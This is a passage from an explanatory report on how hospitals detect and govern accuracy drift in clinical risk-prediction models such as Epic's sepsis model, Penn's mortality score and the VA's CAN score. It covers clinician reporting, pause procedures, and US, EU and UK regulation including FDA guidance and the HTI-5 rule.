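Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the labels. Doctors who have a patient's full medical history and years of experience with a disease have more to check a label against. But in March 2020, doctors treating COVID-19 didn't know the disease either.

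### What one nurse can see

On a real ward, each clinician sees the evidence more slowly and in smaller pieces. Suppose a sepsis model's PPV drops from 12%, its level at Michigan in 2019, to 6%. A nurse who answers 50 alerts would then find three patients with sepsis on average, instead of six. But about one nurse in seven would find three or fewer by chance even if the PPV had stayed at 12%. Nurses would also be used to about seven false alarms in every eight alerts, so another one wouldn't seem strange.

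Fifty such nurses together would find 150 patients instead of 300, and chance variation in that total is typically only about 16. Their combined counts therefore give the hospital overwhelming evidence of a shortfall, even though each nurse alone has almost none.

The calculation assumes that the nurse learns which alerts were right. Often the nurse doesn't, because the shift ends, the patient moves to intensive care, or doctors settle the diagnosis days later. With a model like Penn's, it takes six months to find out whether a prediction was right.

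Missed patients are even harder to notice. On the hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 60% doubles the number of missed patients from 20 to 40. If 40 nurses share the ward's patients, each sees one missed patient on average, up from one for every two nurses. A nurse who sees one has no reason to suspect a new fault, since the model has always missed some patients.

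A hospital could look for these patients by having a doctor review a random sample of records without seeing the scores. Of the ward's unflagged patients, 2.4% deteriorate before the drop and 4.7% after it. A review of 100 of their records would find two or three who deteriorated before the drop and about five after it. That difference is too small to rely on, so the doctor would have to review several hundred records.

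### What clinicians know before the data do

The experiments gave participants one case at a time and no hint of what might be wrong with the advice. In a pandemic, clinicians get such a hint from what they know about the disease. Doctors who had read the first reports of COVID-19 knew that it caused fever. If they also knew that the sepsis model used temperature, they could predict false alarms before their own hospital admitted a single case. Detecting the problem from a chart of outcomes would have required hundreds of patients. The warning about oxygen and NEWS2 also came from clinicians' experience.

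A program without such knowledge can miss even a pandemic of the disease it was built to track. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States, relied too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern. It completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual season, according to Finlayson and colleagues.

So clinicians may be poor at spotting a wrong prediction but good at spotting why predictions will go wrong. The checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that described Michigan's pause, relies on clinicians to do both. Its 14 questions cover changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Nearly all of them come with separate tasks for frontline clinicians and for the hospital's AI committee.

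Eight of the questions ask clinicians to report something that has changed around the model:

- new ways of collecting data, such as a different scanner or laboratory test
- new record-keeping practices, such as a changed template for notes
- patients unlike those the service usually sees
- an unexpected event, such as a new disease
- new incentives to record one diagnosis instead of another
- changes in when and why patients seek care
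- changes in how colleagues treat patients or order tests
- new definitions of a disease

Nurses and doctors directly see some of the changes that can make a model less accurate, and even small changes can matter. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, surgeons' pen marks on the skin changed the specificity of a melanoma detection program by up to 40%. In another, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed the software that stored its measurements. When American insurers and hospitals moved to a new list of diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnosis categories rose or fell by over 20% at once.

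Five questions require clinicians to notice that predictions look wrong, for instance that a model has begun to "systematically overpredict or underpredict risk". A single clinician can rarely know this, for the reasons the 50 alerts illustrate. The committee should treat such a report as a reason to check the pooled data, but should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that the model is sound. The last question requires clinicians to guard against relying too much on the model, and the trial in Pakistan gives little reason to be confident that they can.

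According to the letter, reporting has to be easy, and the committee should tell anyone who reports a concern that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, what it has done. Without a reply, a nurse who reported too many alerts in week one has little reason to report another problem in week five.

### Asking whether staff agree

A hospital can also collect clinicians' judgements one alert at a time. Clinicians using TREWS, a sepsis warning system at Johns Hopkins, record whether they agree with an alert. These responses are available within hours, long before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, and could help answer the question that Michigan's alert counts left open.

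Suppose staff on the invented ward agree with 90% of correct alerts and 20% of false ones. Suppose also that alerts rise from 170 to 240, either because twice as many patients deteriorate or because a new virus gives stable patients a fever.

| | Alerts | Correct alerts | Alerts staff agree with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 170 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| Twice as many patients deteriorate | 240 | 160 | 160 | 67% |
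| New virus, staff judge as well as before | 240 | 80 | 104 | 43% |
| New virus, staff agree with half of the false alarms | 240 | 80 | 152 | 63% |

If staff judge alerts as well as before, the share they agree with rises in the first case and falls in the second, so the committee can tell the two cases apart. But in the last row, which is just as plausible, doctors who can't yet distinguish the new disease from sepsis accept more false alarms, so agreement rises while the model gets worse.

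Agreement can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that others lost their trust in a system after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing within its expected range. Medical Economics, an American trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. One widely known mistake could therefore lead clinicians to override a model much more often, even though the model hasn't changed.

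Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when advice is useful to clinicians. A hospital that counts overrides should therefore check random samples of both accepted and overridden alerts against what happened to the patients.

An oversight program also needs to record the reason for each override. "The patient does not have sepsis" is evidence that the prediction was wrong. "We are already treating it" does not count against the model, although it suggests that the alert came too late to be useful. That answer would be common, because clinicians at Michigan had usually begun to act before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. "No time to respond" is evidence about staffing. Clinicians could choose from these three answers and "new disease or other unusual cause"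 in a few seconds. A program that counts every dismissal as a false alarm will mistake late alerts and overworked nurses for drift.

### From one patient to the whole hospital

The checklist names temporary deactivation as one remedy after an unexpected event, but it doesn't say who may order it. An override affects one patient, while a pause removes warnings from everyone, including patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. It is reasonable to require more authority and more evidence as the number of affected patients grows. One possible division is this:

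| Step | Who may order it | What they record | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override for one patient | The nurse or doctor caring for the patient | A reason from the short list | When the patient's condition changes |
| Pause on one ward | The ward's senior doctor and charge nurse | The suspected cause and the number of alerts | After three days, unless the AI committee extends it |
| Pause across the hospital | The AI committee, or one member on call | The evidence, and how staff will find patients without alerts | After a retest |

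Overriding a score should be easiest when it leads to more care. Nobody should need permission to call a doctor for a patient with a low score. Dismissing a high score is riskier because a nurse who is wrong may delay treatment, so a hospital might require a second opinion above a certain score.

A ward-level pause works well when hospitals put most patients with a new disease on a few wards, because most of the false alarms would come from those wards and the surgical wards could keep their alerts. It also lets the committee compare wards. If agreement falls only on the COVID-19 wards, the new disease is a more likely cause than a software fault. The time limit matters because people rarely complain about missing alerts, so a pause is easy to forget.

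Having a committee member on call helps a hospital act quickly. Michigan already had a committee in April 2020, and a hospital that has to appoint one first will take longer.

### Before the alerts return

During a pause, the model should keep running silently, without showing alerts. The letter recommends this for any model introduced into a new clinical setting, and a hospital full of patients with a new disease is close to a new setting. Outcomes are also easier to interpret when no alert has influenced them.

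The committee should decide in advance what result would be good enough, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. To estimate a PPV of about 12% to within 3 percentage points, it needs the outcomes of roughly 450 flagged patients. Michigan's model flagged about 150 hospital stays a week in 2019, so collecting that many would have taken three weeks, plus the time to establish who had sepsis. The committee would also have to check how many septic patients the model missed, and look separately at patients with and without the new disease, because the average could be acceptable even if the model failed for one group.

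If the model passes for only some patients, the hospital can restore alerts for those and leave the rest paused. Staff then need a notice saying which patients still have no alerts and what kind of error to expect in the others. The notice may help by itself. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 university students classified images of fictitious tissue samples with an AI's help, and those warned about its errors picked up less of its bias. The study did not test clinicians, but a notice takes little effort to write and can be specific. A nurse who reads "This score may be too high in patients with a viral fever" knows what to look for. None of the participants in the experiments with wrong advice had that information.

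## Who is required to watch these models in 2026

The Michigan hospital had chosen to set up a committee that could switch off a model. As of early December 2026, no US rule that covers hospitals in general requires such a committee or sets a deadline for checking that a risk score still works. European and British law goes further for commercial products by requiring manufacturers to keep collecting data after the sale. It sets lighter requirements for hospitals that build their own models.

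### Which scores count as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

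FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The guidance isn't legally binding, but its examples closely resemble several scores hospitals used in 2020.

| Score | Closest example in the guidance | FDA's position on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alarm | Device |
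| Epic Deterioration Index | Software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to spot deterioration | Device |
| Penn's cancer mortality score | An estimate of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The VA's CAN score | The transplant example, or a prediction of hospitalisation for heart failure | Not enforced for the first, device for the second |

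Whether FDA enforces device rules depends largely on how quickly staff have to act. FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions have no time to check how the software reached its result and are more likely to follow it blindly. It therefore doesn't intend to enforce the rules for software that gives a particular estimate of future heart risk, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

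Penn's score looks 180 days ahead and prompts a conversation, so it resembles the transplant example. It might still fail the fourth condition, because few oncologists could review a prediction based on 559 inputs. FDA recommends that software meant to meet that condition alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data. If a low score had come with a note that the patient had no recent blood test, Penn's clinicians might have missed fewer conversations. But Penn's prompts were for high-risk patients, so the hospital would have had to show the note for everyone else too.

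The VA's CAN score is harder to classify because it changes weekly and estimates risk over at least 90 days, while the heart failure example uses daily readings and supports urgent decisions. The 2016 law also separately exempts software used in population health management, and that exemption might cover the score's role in a quality measure.

The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the new guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for sepsis and deterioration alerts. But FDA has reduced its oversight of long-range scores, since its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function.

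### What follows from being a device

A manufacturer doesn't have to recalculate a model's accuracy every few months just because the model is a medical device. US manufacturers must keep records of complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning about them. That deadline starts only once somebody has noticed a problem. Complaints from Michigan's nurses could have started it, but only if the hospital had passed them on and Epic had judged that the fault could seriously injure someone. There were no known complaints at Penn.

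FDA is considering whether to ask for more. On 30 September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. The deadline for comments was 1 December 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request imposes no requirements.

FDA also lets manufacturers get approval for some model changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This could speed up repairs such as recalibration. But the plan is optional, and one written in 2019 is unlikely to have included a test on patients with a disease nobody had seen.

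As a federal agency, the VA is also covered by a White House memorandum of April 2025. It requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that assesses patients' risk, and gave them a year to comply. A duty like this would have given the VA a reason to look for the drift in its score, but the memorandum doesn't specify what to measure. A weekly count of high-risk veterans would have been a form of monitoring without revealing the drift.

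### The end of the federal transparency rule

Until 28 December 2026, another federal rule covers many predictive models that FDA does not regulate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025, a company whose certified software includes a predictive model has had to give users a set of 31 facts about the model, often called a model card. The Nonalgorithmic blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

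A new rule known as HTI-5 removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect two months later. ONC originally proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to the trade outlet Healthcare Dive. The final rule drops 14 but still removes the model card.

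*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift. Those audits were the closest that general federal rules came to requiring anyone to watch a model after a hospital had started using it.

The old rule would have helped Michigan more than Penn or the VA. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* says that a developer must supply the facts for any predictive model it provides as part of a certified product, which would have included Epic's sepsis model. Under the rule, Michigan could have seen in 2018 how Epic had defined sepsis and asked what the company planned to check. But the rule wouldn't have required Epic to measure the model's accuracy at Michigan in April 2020. Penn and the VA had built their own scores, so they would have learned little from a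 vendor's model card.

Nonalgorithmic recounts ONC's three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not bedside doctors.

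That is a good objection, because a description of training data is useful to a committee choosing a threshold, even if it doesn't help a nurse with a sepsis alert. ONC's third reason also leaves a gap. FDA does not intend to enforce its rules for some long-range scores, and the discrimination rule concerns unfair treatment of groups of patients, so a score that misses more dying patients in every group could fall outside both.

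The remaining US oversight is mostly voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment, watch riskier ones more closely, and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital that followed it might well have counted Penn's flags, but the guidance isn't required for accreditation and sets no deadline for finding drift.

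### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act sets the most explicit duties, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment under EU device law, which makes it "high-risk" under the Act. Manufacturers will have to collect data on its performance throughout its life (Article 72). Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous (Article 26). The overseers will need to be able to override the output and spot anomalies, which are difficult for one person to see when looking at one patient.

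The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, so nobody has to comply with them in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028.

The Act requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A hospital using a model like Penn's, which predicts outcomes over 180 days, could meet that minimum and still delete the record of a prediction just as it became possible to check it.

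EU device law already requires some monitoring. A manufacturer must have a plan with indicators and threshold values for judging whether the product's benefits still outweigh its risks. It must also update a safety report at least once a year for higher-risk products and every two years for the class below. If a commercial sepsis model drifted at a European hospital, the manufacturer would have to review its data within a year or two. But the manufacturer chooses the indicators, and a manufacturer that tracked only complaints would miss a model that gave too few alerts.

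Hospitals that build a device for their own use can avoid most of these requirements. They must still review their experience with it and correct problems, but the law doesn't set how often. If Penn were in Europe, it would have had to review its model, but with no deadline.

Great Britain strengthened its rules for manufacturers on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must actively collect safety data, look for trends, and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. A separate NHS standard for hospitals requires a named clinician to manage the risks of health software before and during its use. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care, but the commission cannot impose duties itself.

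None of these rules would have caught the problem at Michigan sooner than its nurses did. They could have helped with the Penn and VA scores, since nobody is known to have noticed either problem at the time, but only if the people responsible had chosen the right measure.

### What hospitals do without a rule

Many American hospitals report that they test their models. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have tested them. In the 2024 survey, about four in five hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored them after deployment.

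*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work with medical AI, including ten specialists in clinical information systems. Nearly all of them knew that models can get worse, but none described a well-funded, structured programme for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals.

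The chief medical informatics officer of one academic centre said that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model once a year. Another interviewee's hospital looked at a tool "at some time point down the road" and compared the results with the published ones. Both hospitals could truthfully report in a survey that they monitor their models.

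A yearly check would probably have been too slow to catch the problem at Penn. If a problem begins at a random time, the next annual check comes six months later on average, and Penn's flags had probably recovered by then.

The interviewees disagreed about who should monitor the models. A machine learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's job, and suspected that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software to take it on. Others worried that hospitals would leave everything to doctors, which a legal expert compared to sending every player except the goalkeeper off the pitch. Engineers who had learned to maintain a model often left for better-paid jobs. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

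Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum and suggest that it is partly deliberate, because a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews support the existence of the vacuum better than they support the claim that it is deliberate. In the published quotations, people mention a shortage of staff and money and the fear of being "left behind", but nobody describes a hospital that avoided monitoring for legal reasons, though people might be reluctant to admit this. The sample was also small and came largely from academic circles, so it provides little evidence about small community hospitals, where monitoring is probably even weaker.

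Some interviewees proposed borrowing rules from elsewhere. One wanted models to have the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check for drift every three months. Such a check would have caught the fall in flags at Penn by September 2020, provided it counted flags.

Another pointed to hospital laboratories. Under US law, a laboratory must validate a test locally even when the FDA has approved it. It must also name a director responsible for its quality and undergo inspections. A similar rule for risk scores would fill the gap in oversight by making one person in each hospital responsible for them. It would also have required Michigan to test Epic's sepsis model before using it, which would probably have revealed the model's weakness before the pandemic.

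### A shared service tested on chest X-rays

Hospitals that can't afford their own monitoring team could share one. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a shared service at two NHS trusts, which are groups of hospitals. Each trust's computers analysed its own data and sent only summary results to a central dashboard. They ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored images to simulate everyday use. Some of the paper's authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

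The service tracked three things that don't require knowing the correct diagnoses: unusual images, changes in how often a program reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted the program's results. It used CUSUM charts to monitor reporting, adjusting for patients' age and sex and testing for a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding. For a finding normally reported on 10% of X-rays, that means a rise to about 18% or a fall to about 5%.

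Luis and colleagues report few unusual images and few changes in the programs' output, but neither result shows much about whether the service can detect drift. They set the limit for an unusual image slightly above the 90th percentile of the data, so just under 10% of images would exceed it regardless of image quality. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a program with ten findings, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, would produce about one false alarm.

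Four readers at each trust judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the programs stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, which Luis and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of growing over-reliance. But the readers may also have learned which of the programs' findings to trust, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without correct diagnoses to check the readings against.

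The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could report on images and program output for only one trust. A service that kept a six-month mortality model's predictions for only 30 days could never compare them with the outcomes.

A service like this would have had mixed results in 2020. At Michigan, it would have shown the surge in alerts, which the nurses already knew about. Penn's clinics recorded nearly 10,000 visits a month from June to December 2020, so a chart of flagged visits would probably have revealed a problem within weeks. At the VA, the service would have missed the problem unless it also received data on patient outcomes.

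### Mandatory audits and drift limits

Supporters of mandatory audits can point to a Medicare programme that does not involve risk scores. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, show that the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised that to 84% by approving more than half of the requests the AI had not. Nonalgorithmic argues that this came to light only because the government had checked and kept records.

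An audit requirement would also remove any legal advantage in not knowing how well a model performs, because a hospital that had to measure performance couldn't later claim it had no way to learn of a problem.

The case against audits is strongest for small hospitals because, apart from the cost, they take too long to see enough patients. In three weeks, Michigan could collect the roughly 450 flagged patients needed for a usable estimate of its model's PPV. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year that flagged the same 18% of them would need 15 months, by which time the first wave of a pandemic would be long over. Small hospitals could pool their results, but a good average could then hide one hospital where the model fails.

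A fixed drift limit, which would force a hospital to suspend a model whose accuracy falls too far, has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on the measure the law uses. If the law allowed PPV to fall by no more than a fifth, the VA's score would have broken the limit with a fall of 22%, although it ranked veterans about as well as before. If the law instead limited the fall in AUROC, the VA's score would have passed, and Penn's probably would have too, despite the patients it missed. Epic's first sepsis model, which was already poor in 2019, could have met either limit as long as it got no worse.

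Such limits could also remove useful tools. CONCERN reduced deaths in its trial, so patients could die if a rule made a hospital switch it off because its PPV fell in a quiet winter. Hospitals that couldn't afford the audits might also decline to adopt a helpful model.

A duty to measure and report avoids most of these problems, since it leaves the decision about a model to people who can look into the cause. It could also be cheap where a count is enough, because hospitals could report monthly totals of alerts, patients scored and missing inputs from data already on their computers, without reviewing medical records. Checking outcomes such as sepsis is more expensive, so a regulator could reasonably require more of it from large hospitals than from small ones.

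### Who should pay

HTI-5 shifts work from vendors to hospitals. According to Pennic, the government estimates the savings at $1.55 billion in present value, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, not just the AI part, and counts what software developers save. It leaves out the cost to hospitals that now have to negotiate for the same information or find it out by testing. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large health system can insist on that, but a rural hospital with one possible supplier has little bargaining power.

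Making vendors pay would reduce duplicated work when many hospitals use the same model. Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to decide whether a flagged patient had sepsis. Reviewing 450 records would then take about 110 hours, and doing this once a year at all 731 hospitals with the second version of Epic's sepsis model would take more than 80,000 hours. A vendor could spread the cost of reviewing a well-chosen sample over all its customers and correct a shared fault once. Vendors also know exactly how their models calculate a score.

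Vendors don't have patients' outcomes unless hospitals share them, and vendors also have an interest in good results. Epic's first sepsis model scored much better under the company's own definition of sepsis than under the one Michigan's researchers used. If vendors pay for the monitoring, someone else should define the outcome and choose the sample.

The fairest way to split the cost is probably for each party to pay for what it controls. The vendor would pay for monitoring software, tests across many hospitals and repairs. The hospital would pay to check its own threshold, data and staff response, none of which a vendor can judge from outside. A hospital that built its own model, as at Penn and the VA, has no vendor to share the cost, so it should include monitoring in the budget for building the model.
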